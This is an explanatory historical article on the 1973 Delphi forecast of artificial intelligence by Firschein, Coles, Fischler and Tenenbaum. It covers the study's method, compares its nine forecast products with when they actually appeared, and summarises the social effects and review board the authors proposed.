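# L. Stephen Coles and the 1973 Delphi forecast of artificial intelligence

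## L. Stephen Coles and how the study was made

The 1973 Delphi forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) was a survey of specialists in the field. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see how the group answered and may revise their own answers. The forecast's four authors, all researchers in California, listed intelligent machines that did not yet exist, which they called products, and asked when each would arrive and how it would affect society. One product was a talking typewriter that would take dictation at the speed of normal speech. They asked the experts when they expected a first working version of each product (the prototype date) and when they expected it to be on sale (the commercial date).

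Firschein, Fischler and colleagues presented the results to other AI researchers in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, at the third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) at Stanford University in August 1973. They presented them to engineers in *Intelligent machines are on the way*, in the July 1974 issue of IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Both publications concern separate products with separate uses, rather than human-level AI, meaning a machine with the general intelligence of an adult human. The abstract of the IJCAI paper begins with the concession that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought.

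Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto. L. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at the Artificial Intelligence Center of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in nearby Menlo Park, where Tenenbaum directed the work on machine perception. Firschein is listed first on both publications and headed the Technology Forecasting and Assessment Project of the San Francisco chapter of the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Both he and Fischler had chaired that chapter. The shorthand "Firschein–Coles" omits two of the study's four authors, Fischler and Tenenbaum. Coles announced the project to the field and, as editor of its newsletter, was writing about the prospects of AI while the study was taking shape.

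### Coles's career

Coles took his doctorate in systems and communication sciences at Carnegie, now Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, where he studied under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research. In the August 1973 newsletter of SIGART (1973), the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), he noted the coincidence that he, his fellow editor Richard Fikes, and the group's outgoing and incoming chairmen had all been Newell's students at the same time, seven or eight years earlier. He added that Newell's teaching still shaped how all four approached AI.

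At SRI his main interest was getting computers to deal with ordinary English. He published papers on a program that answered questions about pictures (1968), on talking to a robot in English (1969) and on using theorem-proving programs to retrieve information (1972). The largest of these efforts was ENGLAW, a two-year project whose final report he sent to the National Science Foundation in November 1972. According to the abstract in SIGART (1972), ENGLAW held 128 physical laws and effects from a reference textbook, took questions about them in English, and used deductive inference to find answers. Coles also worked on problem-solving programs for a computer-controlled robot. SRI's mobile robot, Shakey, planned its own actions and could recover from some of its mistakes. At the 1973 conference he chaired a session on natural-language systems and co-wrote a second paper, on the design of a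 low-cost general-purpose robot. By then he had lectured at Stanford, Berkeley and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

Coles took over the SIGART Newsletter with the October 1972 issue. SIGART had 1,577 members that year, making it the fourth largest of the ACM's special interest groups. The newsletter carried conference reports, abstracts, chess games and his own reviews of books, novels and television programmes. He and Fikes also began to put it on the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, where they expected readers to see an issue three or four weeks before the printed copy.

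Coles later left AI for medicine. He qualified as a physician and helped found the Gerontology Research Group in Los Angeles, which checks the ages of people said to have reached 110. He is probably better known for that work than for his computing research. He died in December 2014.

### His views on AI in print

Coles defended AI as a field but was wary of promises about it. His note on chess in the October 1972 newsletter shows both attitudes. Interest in the game was high after Bobby Fischer's match with Boris Spassky, and Coles asked how far computers were from the best players. On the United States Chess Federation's rating scale, he put the best program at about 1500 and Fischer at 2824. He said the gap existed because no chess program of the time could abstract, generalise or learn. He also reported the view of the mathematician I. J. Good, a strong chess player, that once a program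 could defeat the world champion, we would be no more than five years from an "ultra-intelligent machine", one superior to humans in every aspect of thought.

Coles reported this without endorsing it, citing a magazine column by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. The prediction failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but no such machine had appeared by 2002. The note also wrongly assumed that a program would need general mental powers to reach the top level of chess. Deep Blue won largely by searching very many positions very fast.

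In the same issue Coles described a 1968 bet by Michie and two American researchers, John McCarthy and Seymour Papert, that a program would beat the chess master David Levy within ten years. Coles asked his readers whether this reminded them of a ten-year prediction "made in 1957 by a gentleman from Pittsburgh". He evidently meant Herbert Simon, Newell's close collaborator, who had forecast that a computer would soon be chess champion. So when Coles helped run a forecast of AI soon afterward, he already knew how earlier ones had turned out, including the one from his teacher's circle.

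Coles knew the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and reviewed his new book against the possibility of AI, *What Computers Can't Do*. Coles thought the book's main fallacy was to treat human thought and the contexts it draws on as infinite, when they might only be very large, which a finite machine could handle. But he credited Dreyfus with a major contribution, the idea that a truly intelligent machine must have a body. He added that Dreyfus had watched a film of the robot Shakey and denied that it had a body.

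A second dispute came closer to the subject of the Delphi study. In May 1972, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published an article in *Science* on the effects of computers on society, much of it hostile to AI. Weizenbaum told Coles that it had drawn more than 250 letters, but only three or four from computer scientists. Coles wrote in December that his own was the only seriously critical letter among those few. *Science* had printed it in November with Weizenbaum's rebuttal. Coles asked SIGART's members to read both sides and write in. He said he wanted a discussion of what their field might do to society, not a show of loyalty to it.

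The December issue also contains Coles's only discussion of future hardware. He passed on a published estimate that within 25 years a single-chip computer would execute 20 million instructions a second and cost about a dollar. He thought the social significance would be "staggering" even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and he asked readers what such machines would mean for AI. He was more guarded about software. After a conference session in which researchers compared programming languages on a small block-stacking puzzle, some of those present hoped that the right approach would make the long, tangled programs short. Coles disagreed because he believed the complexity was inherent in the problem and would reappear somewhere in any solution.

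Coles mostly left his largest target, the Lighthill report, for others to criticize. Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, had surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1972. He sorted the field into advanced automation, the computer-based study of the nervous system, and the building of robots, which served as a bridge between the other two. He was cautiously optimistic about the first two and saw little future in the third. The Council held the report back for over a year and released it in May 1973, about when Edinburgh, the largest British centre, lost much of its funding. AI researchers replied that Lighthill had misdescribed their field. In a *Science* article that SIGART reprinted, Marvin Minsky of MIT defended robots as tools for studying intelligence, whatever their practical use.

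Coles had planned an editorial on the Lighthill report's "adverse impact", but he dropped it in the August 1973 newsletter because, he wrote, a critique by the British-based researcher Pat Hayes "covers virtually all of the criticisms I planned to make and more". He recommended Hayes's article instead and invited American researchers to send him their comments first, so that they could respond jointly to the Council's chairman, Sir Brian Flowers. Coles clearly opposed the report, but his own arguments against it never appeared in the newsletter. The Delphi study was not a reply to Lighthill, since Coles had announced it seven months before the Council released the report.

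### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, developed the Delphi method, and its *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) set the pattern for later studies. Gordon and Helmer wanted expert judgement without a committee meeting, where a glib speaker can win people over and those who have stated an opinion in public are reluctant to give it up. They therefore sent out questionnaires and reported the answers back between rounds. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least once, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, each with its own topic, such as automation or space, received four questionnaires about two months apart.

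The panel on scientific breakthroughs shows how the rounds worked. In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the experts to name inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years, and reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second, each expert estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which each expert gave the item a 50 per cent chance of existing. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of those years was 1975, and the middle half fell between 1972 and 1988. Gordon and Helmer judged this a reasonable consensus, announced it in the third round, and asked anyone who disagreed strongly to explain why.

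Items with less agreement went back to the panel, sometimes in more precise wording. For the chemical control of heredity, the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033 at first and from 1989 to 2015 in the next round, while the median moved from 1993 to 2000. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that clearer questions had helped increase agreement, because both the wording and the panel's membership had changed between rounds. Panelists in a Delphi study can also converge on a wrong date. Among the objections to their method, Gordon and Helmer listed the difficulty of judging how expert each panelist is, a problem the AI study also faced nine years later.

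### The product list and the workshop

Coles announced the AI study in October 1972, in his first issue as editor. He called it a major project for the coming year, intended to find the relative probabilities of particular technical achievements and their consequences for society. The San Francisco Bay Area chapters of SIGART, the World Future Society, and the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society had agreed to design the questionnaire together. Coles thought the newsletter or the ARPA network might be used to distribute it nationwide, and he invited readers to help design it. The Spectrum article does not indicate that either channel was used.

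The authors first surveyed existing products and research. They used this survey to work out which capabilities AI was likely to gain, proposed products that would depend on those capabilities, and repeated the process until they were satisfied with the list, which initially had 21 products. The authors thought this preparation was valuable in itself because they had to confront the basic problems of the field before they asked anyone to predict dates.

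They put the list to two groups. One was a workshop of the San Francisco chapter of the IEEE society, where they asked participants to act as consultants to an imaginary company named International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc. In the scenario, the company's board had spent a good deal of money hiring some of the best people in the field and was ready to choose its first product line. The technical staff had prepared the list of 21, and the board wanted to know whether the products were feasible, where the problems lay, how the company might market them, and what effects they might have on society.

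The workshop agreed that a group of these products was feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, by the late 1980s. Firschein and colleagues illustrate nine of them in the article and name four more, but they do not identify the other eight or explain what the workshop concluded about them. Anyone who reads only the article therefore sees mainly products that a group of engineers had already found plausible. The workshop's fictional company may also have encouraged optimism, since a company that has hired its staff and is choosing a product line presumably expects to make something. The 15-year figure is the workshop's judgment of a whole class of machines, reached in open discussion, and not a result of the Delphi survey.

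### The panel and its three rounds

The second group was the Delphi panel, which worked in parallel with the workshop. Before it began, the authors tried a draft of the questionnaire on AI experts at SRI and on specialists in the Delphi method at two nearby organisations, the Institute for the Future in Menlo Park and Pacific House Associates in Palo Alto. Their suggestions led to several changes to the questions and the list of products. The authors were particularly worried about wording, since a question can be worded in a way that prejudges the answer, and even after the trial they had to define several products more precisely as the study went on.

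Forty-one AI experts took part, including members of the council behind the IJCAI conferences. They answered in three rounds, which took each expert about five hours in total. After each round, the authors combined the individual judgements into a group response and sent it back so that participants could revise or add to their earlier answers. The authors found that the method worked best when they also interviewed the experts in person after a round, because people made comments in conversation that they would not have written down.

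Forty-one is a respectable number for a small field and well above the 14 or 15 replies that each RAND panel returned per round. But the Spectrum article gives much less detail about its panel than Gordon and Helmer's report does about theirs. It doesn't list the members or give the number of people invited or the number who stayed to the end. The experts were also judging the prospects of their own profession. The authors contacted critics of AI and cite Dreyfus, but they present this separately from the panel. One critic compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. The authors also knew that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate the longer term.

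All these figures come from the Spectrum article and may not describe the study as it stood in August 1973. According to both the article and the abstract of the IJCAI paper, the study first marked out the areas of AI and proposed hypothetical products, then used a Delphi survey to ask AI experts about dates, applications and implications. The abstract doesn't give the number of rounds, panel members or products. Only ten months separate Coles's announcement from the conference, so the article may describe a later stage of the work. The abstract mentions both prototype and commercial dates, whereas the article gives only prototype dates, each as a single rough figure such as "about 1980", with no indication of how widely the experts disagreed. For further details, the article refers readers to a paper of the same title that Tenenbaum and Firschein gave at an IEEE convention in 1974, and to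 a forthcoming IEEE report to the National Science Foundation.

### Faults the authors admitted

Firschein and colleagues acknowledged problems with the study. Five hours was a lot to ask of busy people for what the authors called "extracurricular studies". Some of the experts disagreed with part or all of the Delphi approach but did not think it worth the effort to revise the questionnaire, and they answered half-heartedly. This is arguably worse than refusing, because a refusal visibly reduces the size of the panel, while a careless answer is included in the group response and then presented to the other experts as their colleagues' opinion. The authors did not estimate how many answers were half-hearted.

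The other fault was in how participants rated their own expertise. Nobody knows every part of AI equally well, so the study asked participants to rate their own knowledge, and better-informed answers were meant to count for more. The ratings clustered in the middle, around "moderately expert". The authors believed that true experts had rated themselves modestly and novices had inflated their abilities. Suppose answers were weighted in proportion to a self-rating on an invented scale of one to five. On the question of the talking typewriter, a leading speech researcher should choose five and a newcomer one, which would give the researcher's answer five times the weight. If both chose three, their answers would count equally.

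The authors tried to correct for this by "calibrating" the responses with a technique that Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future had developed. They did not describe the technique in the magazine or report how much it changed any of the dates. They doubted that there was any valid way around the problem.

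## The products forecast, their dates and what happened

The study had separate forecast dates for prototypes and commercial products because a machine that works in a laboratory may be years away from one that customers can buy. A prototype only has to work with its builders standing by, while a commercial product also has to be reliable and cheap enough to sell. Jerry Gleason of SRI toured robot laboratories in Japan early in 1973, and his report in the April issue of the SIGART Newsletter (1973) described a machine at Hitachi that could assemble simple structures from blocks by following a drawing of the finished structure. The machine was a prototype in the study's sense, and it gave little idea of when a factory could order one.

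The comparison below uses the prototype dates of the nine products illustrated in IEEE Spectrum (1974). The sixteen-page IJCAI paper by Firschein and colleagues is the place to look for the commercial dates, the spread of the experts' answers and the eight unnamed products. Without the spread, readers can't tell whether the experts agreed closely on "about 1980" or gave widely different dates.

The table compares the forecast date for each prototype with when a machine first did everything in the product's description and when a narrower version existed. A demonstration counts because the forecasts are for prototypes.

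| Product | What it had to do | Prototype date | Narrower version | Full description met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise individuals by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | By 1974 | 1985, with a human check |
| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions, look up a catalogue, make up orders | About 1980 | By 1974 | By 2016 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose from biological tests and patients' answers | About 1980 | By 1974 | 2025–26, on simulated cases |
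| Industrial robot with eye–hand coordination | Inspect and assemble products in many kinds of factory | About 1980 | By 1973 | No clear date |
| Universal game player | Play many games at any level up to master, and learn new ones as a person does | About 1980 | 2005 | 2026 for learning; master-level play untested |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming data, connect facts, draw inferences | Early 1980s | By 1974 | 2025, on request only |
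| Robot tutor | Teach almost as well as a human, using speech and bodily signals | Early 1980s | By 1974 | 2025, without bodily signals |
| Talking typewriter | Type continuous speech as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s | Mid-1980s | 2016–17, on recorded speech |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs | Mid-1980s | 1982 | Not met |

Workshop participants also thought four unpictured products likely within 15 years: an automated inquiry system, a personal biological model that would monitor a patient's body functions, an "insightful" weather analysis system, and a machine–animal symbiont, which would use an animal's brain and visual system to augment a machine. The article gives no prototype dates for them.

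### The talking typewriter

In 1974 a voice typewriter could reliably transcribe a vocabulary of about 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time. Some businesses already used speech recognition at this level, letting supermarket clerks speak prices instead of keying them in and baggage handlers call out flight numbers to route luggage. Continuous speech was much harder, and a machine could handle it only if the vocabulary was similarly small and the machine had enough information about those words to resolve ambiguities. The panel expected a voice typewriter that could handle normal speech by the mid-1980s.

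A partial version arrived on time. By the mid-1980s, IBM's experimental system Tangora had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, but the speaker had to pause after each one. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, let ordinary users speak without pausing. It still made more mistakes than a good typist, and users spent a lot of time correcting them.

Reaching the error rate took another two decades. In October 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, compared their system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. The transcribers got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong, and the system did about as well. Researchers at IBM then measured a more careful group of transcribers at 5.1 per cent, which made Microsoft's claim of parity look premature. Microsoft's system reached 5.1 per cent in August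 2017.

By this measure the forecast was about 30 years early, but the comparison isn't exact. Two strangers talking on the telephone are harder to transcribe than one person dictating into a good microphone, so a machine may have matched a typist at office dictation somewhat sooner. On the other hand, the 2016 system combined several models and worked from recordings, whereas the product description requires keeping up with a live speaker.

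### The universal game player

The strongest game programs of the early 1970s were specialists. In August 1972 a program from Northwestern University won its third United States computer chess championship in a row, but its chess methods would not have helped it play bridge. According to the tournament report in the SIGART Newsletter (1972), it won each of its games by weakening the opponent's pawns and advancing its own. Over the three championships, it had won all nine of its games.

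By 1974 the best chess programs had reached class B, one class above the 1500 rating that Coles had reported two years earlier. Other programs played champion-level checkers and poor Go, according to IEEE Spectrum. The authors stressed that people had programmed each game separately, using knowledge and representations "painfully derived" from their own play. The universal player, forecast for about 1980, was to let its owner teach it a new game "as one would teach a human opponent".

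For decades, progress came mostly on individual games, as with Deep Blue, which could play only chess. The first real attempt at generality with a public test was the General Game Playing competition, which Stanford researchers started in 2005. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in formal logic and had to play without human help. This was narrower than the forecast product, because people don't normally explain games to each other in formal logic. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, but it trained separately for each and played millions of games against itself, far more than a person would play with it.

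ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to the learning that the authors had in mind. Players have to work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games by trial and error, without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the games and that the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard test setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

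These results put the learning part of the forecast about 46 years late. ARC-AGI-3 is harder than what the panel forecast in that no teacher explains anything, but easier in that its games have no skilled opponent. The product's description also includes master-level play at games such as chess and bridge, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure.

### The automatic diagnostician

Automated diagnosis seemed a safer forecast because by 1974 computers could already interpret X-rays and electrocardiograms, and several programs took a patient's symptoms, history and test results and returned a diagnosis or a request for more data. The panel expected prototypes that accepted data directly from patients by about 1980. IEEE Spectrum lists the difficulties: a machine could not observe a patient, programmers had to start from scratch for each application, and medical knowledge was itself crude.

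Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, soon did well in narrow areas. Stanford's MYCIN recommended drugs for serious infections. In a 1979 test on meningitis cases, outside specialists rated 65 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members. PUFF, which interpreted measurements of lung function, was in regular use by the mid-1980s. It was probably the closest to a diagnostician of the programs available by the forecast date, though it covered only one kind of test.

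INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. In 1982 its developers tried it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which called for 43 diagnoses. The program got 25 of them right, the patients' own doctors got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases got 35. So a general diagnostic program existed within two years of the forecast date and did nearly as well as the treating doctors on these cases, but people had to select and enter all the findings.

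Expectations for expert systems then exceeded what the programs could do. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article reporting that some supporters imagined a system that would pool the knowledge of many specialists and outperform any doctor. The article correctly described this as "years and years away".

Microsoft's study in *Science*, which the company describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), used cases from the same journal as the Pittsburgh test. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.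 Microsoft first described the system in June 2025, so the full description dates from 2025 or 2026, some 45 years after the date forecast.

The hard cases favour a machine with very broad knowledge over a generalist, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are therefore better evidence for everyday medicine, and the gap there is still large. But the cases were simulated, neither the system nor the physicians examined a patient, and the experiment did not test the first difficulty on the 1974 list.

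### The other six products

The forecast for the industrial robot was the most accurate. A second Hitachi robot that Gleason saw used a television camera to find blocks on a moving conveyor belt, track one and pick it up. IEEE Spectrum credits this to Hitachi's earlier Mark I model, but Gleason, who watched the demonstration, says it was the Mark III. General Motors had a laboratory system that found the studs on a hub by sight and mounted a wheel on them. By the early 1980s the company was using a vision-guided robot to sort castings in a Canadian foundry. The panel's date for eye–hand coordination was about right, or possibly too late. The product description also included inspection and assembly in a wide variety of factories, and no single demonstration can show when robots became able to do that.

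Automatic identification came a few years late. The Identimat 2000, already on the market in 1974, identified people by measuring their hands. Systems that used faces, fingerprints or voices had trouble distinguishing more than 50 to 100 people. In August 1985 California's new fingerprint computer searched its files and matched a print from a stolen car to Richard Ramirez, the serial killer known as the Night Stalker. Examiners confirmed the match, so this was arguably not yet the fully automatic system the panel expected in the late 1970s.

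The order taker could already talk in 1974, when one commercial voice system had a vocabulary of 16,000 words, but recognizing customers' speech was harder. A machine of the time could handle orders for about 500 items, and beyond that customers had to give code numbers. In 1996 the stockbroker Charles Schwab introduced a telephone service that recognized spoken requests for share prices but did not take orders. By 2016 Amazon's customers could order from a catalogue of millions of products by speaking to a device at home.

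The main difficulty with the automated intelligence system in 1974 was that programs could not acquire their own knowledge. They could group data or search for a chain of inferences between two facts, but people had to filter the input for relevance and put it into a suitable form. Ten years later, the *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes mentioned almost the same product, called "information fusion", and put it as far off as the superhuman diagnostician. OpenAI's deep research tool, released in February 2025, gathers material from many websites and writes a report on it. It runs on request, whereas the machine described in 1974 would monitor its sources continuously.

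The best teaching programs of 1974 let a student interrupt with unexpected questions, and researchers were planning programs that would model what the student understood. Good evidence of a tutor near the level of a human teacher came only in 2025, when Greg Kestin and colleagues reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a well-designed class. The students typed their answers, and the tutor did not use the "bio-sensed responses" in the description.

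The forecast clearly failed only for artificial organs. In December 1982 surgeons in Utah gave a dentist, Barney Clark, a mechanical heart, and he lived for 112 days attached to a large air compressor. A French company, Carmat, built a heart that uses sensors to adjust its own output, and surgeons first implanted it in 2013. But the product described in the forecast also includes artificial lungs and livers, and the devices must keep the whole body in balance. Surgeons still treat a failed liver by transplanting another one.

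### The obstacles the authors named

After its forecasts, the paper listed fundamental problems that AI had not solved. The first was representation. People can often make a problem easier by looking at it differently. A programmer could give a computer one representation of a problem, but nobody knew how to make the computer find a better one for itself.

Perception was the second. A camera or microphone produces far more data than a program can use, and the program has to pick out the objects or words that matter before it can compare them with its stored knowledge. People often use a guess about the whole of a thing to recognise its parts. Machines of the time usually had to work upward from the parts, and there were too many possible interpretations for them to handle. Many people still expected quick progress. Gleason reported in the SIGART Newsletter that Japan's government had begun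 an eight-year, $100 million project to recognise printed characters, pictures, solid objects, speech and sentences by 1978.

The third problem was language. One example described a car that runs over a toy in a driveway. In the sentences that follow, "it" refers to several different things, one of which had to be "repaved". A reader knows this must be the driveway, because people don't pave toys. A computer would need an enormous store of such ordinary knowledge, including some just to recognize spoken words, because pauses in speech do not reliably mark where words begin and end.

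The last problem was reasoning with many facts. Theorem-proving programs slowed down with each fact they received, even if it was irrelevant, and they could not handle contradictions. A person knows that a whale is a mammal but can treat it as a fish when that is convenient. John Laski of the University of Essex had been harsher in the April 1973 SIGART Newsletter. He argued that automatic theorem proving had reached a plateau far below what its pioneers could reasonably have expected, and that better hardware would make no difference. He thought researchers had borrowed their logic from mathematicians, who keep it as sparse as possible because they want to study it, and that anyone who wants to use a logic needs a richer one.

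These obstacles explain a good part of the delay. The typewriter had to find words in continuous speech, and the authors said that the tutor depended on progress in language understanding. The intelligence system had to judge relevance, and the game player had to form its own representation of a new game. The industrial robot, which came closest to its forecast date, could avoid much of the perception problem because engineers control the lighting and the parts in a factory. The list does not cover artificial organs, whose difficulties were mostly biological.

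The list is a weaker guide to how the problems would be solved. The authors thought that a computer would need to know the structure of a language, and often its meaning, to separate speech into words. But speech recognition improved mainly through statistical methods, and later neural networks, that learned from large collections of recordings. These methods needed far more data and computing power than any laboratory had in 1974, and the list includes neither shortage.

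The early 1980s was a bold date for a prototype tutor if it needed a breakthrough in language understanding and the authors thought that sophisticated communication was still beyond any program. The experts may have imagined simpler machines than the descriptions suggest, or they may have expected the breakthroughs to come soon. The article doesn't include the experts' reasons for their dates, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

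### The warning about forecasting errors

The authors warn that people overestimate the near future and underestimate the longer term, but they do not mention adjusting their own dates to allow for this. The first half of the warning describes their results well. Most of the products took 30 to 45 years longer than the panel expected, though nearly all proved possible. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online forum post, describes a similar pattern among past futurists, who were much better at judging what was feasible than when it would arrive.

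Some earlier forecasts about computing were more accurate. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked a list of 100 innovations that forecasters had drawn up in 1967. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications proved correct, against less than half in every other field. Albright argues that the capabilities of these technologies were already rising steadily in 1967 and their costs falling, so forecasters could extend the trend. The AI panel had no such trend for language understanding or perception. Its task was also harder because it had to name a date within the next decade or so, while the 1967 list covered the rest of the century.

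The second half of the warning is difficult to test, since none of the nine dates is later than the mid-1980s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had made a similar point in 1963. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that people extend the present in a straight line and cannot foresee sudden changes of direction, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane. The product list shows some of this tendency. It lists the tutor, the diagnostician, the game player and the intelligence system as four separate machines, but by 2026 the best versions of all four ran on general-purpose language models.

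## The effects on society that the study expected

According to Kling's *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (SIGART newsletter, October 1973), the panel also judged how people would likely use each product, how desirable each use was, and what would follow from it. The likely uses included finding facts and references in a library. The experts considered items such as "increased utility of data bases" and "greater opportunity for censorship". They thought that automatic diagnostic equipment, or a personal biological model for monitoring patients in intensive care, would have "high-potential significance".

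The authors described the likelihood of most effects in words, in the captions to the drawings of the nine products in IEEE Spectrum. They did not print numerical ratings in the magazine.

| Expected effect | Product | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Some workers lose their jobs; shopping habits change | Voice-response order taker | "probably" |
| Doctors' role and training change | Automatic diagnostician | "likely" |
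| Secretaries lose their jobs or do very different work | Talking typewriter | "very possible" |
| Production workers lose their jobs | Industrial robot | "possible" |
| People live longer, perhaps adding to population pressure | Automatic diagnostician | "possible" |
| The public takes more interest in intellectual games | Universal game player | "possible" |
| Shops change in character | Voice-response order taker | "perhaps" |
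| Government monitors individuals | Automatic identification system | "apprehension" that it may |
| People lose interest in television | Universal game player | "somewhat doubtful" |
| People live much longer | Computer-controlled artificial organs | "more doubtful" |

The order is rough, because readers can't tell whether "very possible" meant more or less than "likely", or how far the experts disagreed. Readers also mostly have to infer desirability from words in the captions such as "apprehension". The two entries on longer life may be consistent even though they seem to conflict, since better diagnosis could help almost anyone who falls ill, while artificial organs would help only people whose own organs had failed.

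### Jobs

The authors used their strongest language about factories. They considered the loss of production jobs only "possible", but thought it raised "a potentially serious economic and social problem". The benefits they listed were safer factories and more reliable goods, perhaps tailored to individual tastes. They gave no similar warning about the jobs of secretaries or order clerks, although they thought changes there were at least as likely.

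The study expected doctors' role and the education they would need to change, but did not mention unemployment. It expected patients who lived far from a medical centre to benefit most. The caption for the robot tutor lists no social effects, which is odd for a machine meant to teach nearly as well as a person.

Secretaries' work did change, but largely because of the personal computer rather than the voice typewriter. By the 1990s many managers were writing their own letters on personal computers, some two decades before speech recognition became as accurate as a human transcriber.

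### Government monitoring and the concentration of decisions

Two of the products, automatic identification and the automated intelligence system, could help a government monitor its citizens. The authors expected businesses to use automatic identification to protect transactions and control entry to secure areas, and they reported the fear that governments would use it to monitor people. The automated intelligence system could do something similar by connecting facts from many sources. However, its caption lists monitoring citizens' actions as a possible government use, along with supplying new information for policy, and gives no warning like the one about automatic identification.

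They also thought that machines might concentrate decision-making in fewer hands, and that people might come to depend completely on machines for tasks such as weather prediction and economic forecasting. The authors gave each possibility part of a single sentence and did not explain who would make the decisions, or why depending on a forecasting machine that worked well would be a problem.

### Company, care and human uniqueness

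The study discusses personal life in more detail. Some of the machines were expected to provide domestic and health care, conversation, entertainment, companionship and "even physical gratification". If people got these from machines, they might have less direct contact with one another. The researchers were unsure what effect this would have, and thought behavioural scientists, and probably mental health practitioners, should take an intense interest in it.

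They expected another psychological effect as machines took over activities that had set humans apart from animals and from other machines. People would have to face more directly the question of whether they were unique, and this might affect them profoundly. Artificial organs raised a legal version of that question, which was when a mechanically augmented person is dead and when that person becomes a machine. The authors thought such organs might also lead to cyborgs, organisms with electromechanical parts that adapt them to severe environments.

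### The safety argument and the review board

The authors based their safety argument on existing mobile robots, some of which they said were fast and powerful enough to injure people they met while doing their tasks. A device that combined mobility, speed, strength and unpredictability could be extremely hazardous, especially around children or in uncontrolled places. The combination matters because a factory can fence off a strong machine that stays in one place and repeats the same movement, but a fence is of little use with a robot that chooses its own route through a house.

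The authors therefore asked whether designers should be free to release autonomous devices into city streets, homes and offices without a review procedure. They then turned to machines whose programs must include value judgements. Somebody must express such a judgement as an algorithm, and somebody else may think the result antisocial. They asked who should decide, and how anyone could check that the algorithm was sound. The article gives no example, but a program that chose which patients a hospital should treat first would raise both questions.

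They proposed a review board like those that dealt with safety and ethics in medicine. Its members could come from the AI community, with legal, political and other advisers as needed. It would keep the public and decision-makers informed about intelligent machines, and could recommend legislation, establish standards and suggest safety guidelines for robots working among people.

In the month the article appeared, President Nixon signed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health funds for research on human subjects to have medical review boards. A medical board examines each study before it starts and can refuse permission. The proposed AI board could advise and set standards, but the article did not mention any power to stop a particular machine. The proposal therefore only partly answers the article's first question, because a designer could still release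 a dangerous robot unless legislators had acted on the board's advice. It is also weak on who decides what is antisocial, because a board drawn mainly from AI researchers would be judging its own profession's work.

### Kling's reply

Rob Kling, of the University of California, Irvine, had already raised a similar objection to the Delphi panel. Kling was an AI researcher who was listed to speak at the same 1973 conference about a program called Fuzzy Planner, and he later became known for studying how organisations use computers. In the SIGART newsletter, he praised the Delphi study as the first comprehensive study of AI's possible impacts and "a serious venture". But he criticised his colleagues' general interest in the subject, writing that talk of social impacts served "a ritual function" by letting scientists show that they were responsible while describing the likely effects of their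 own work as benign.

Kling's example was a special session at the conference on the social implications of AI, chaired by Lou Fein. The session dwelt on AI as a theory of the mind and on remote possibilities such as an automated courtroom judge. It neglected the products in the Delphi study, which had been presented earlier at the conference. Kling thought this self-serving. Sponsors such as the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, wanted technologies as well as theories, and over the next 10 to 20 years the technologies might matter most.

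His main argument was that AI would affect society in the same way as other computing. Expensive systems go first to organisations that already have money and power, and make them more powerful. Finance and police were among the first city departments to automate, and many of the most advanced federal applications were in the Defense Department. How the systems were used then depended on the organisation's policies. The FBI, for instance, did not add the outcomes of cases to its computerised arrest files, though this was technically easy.

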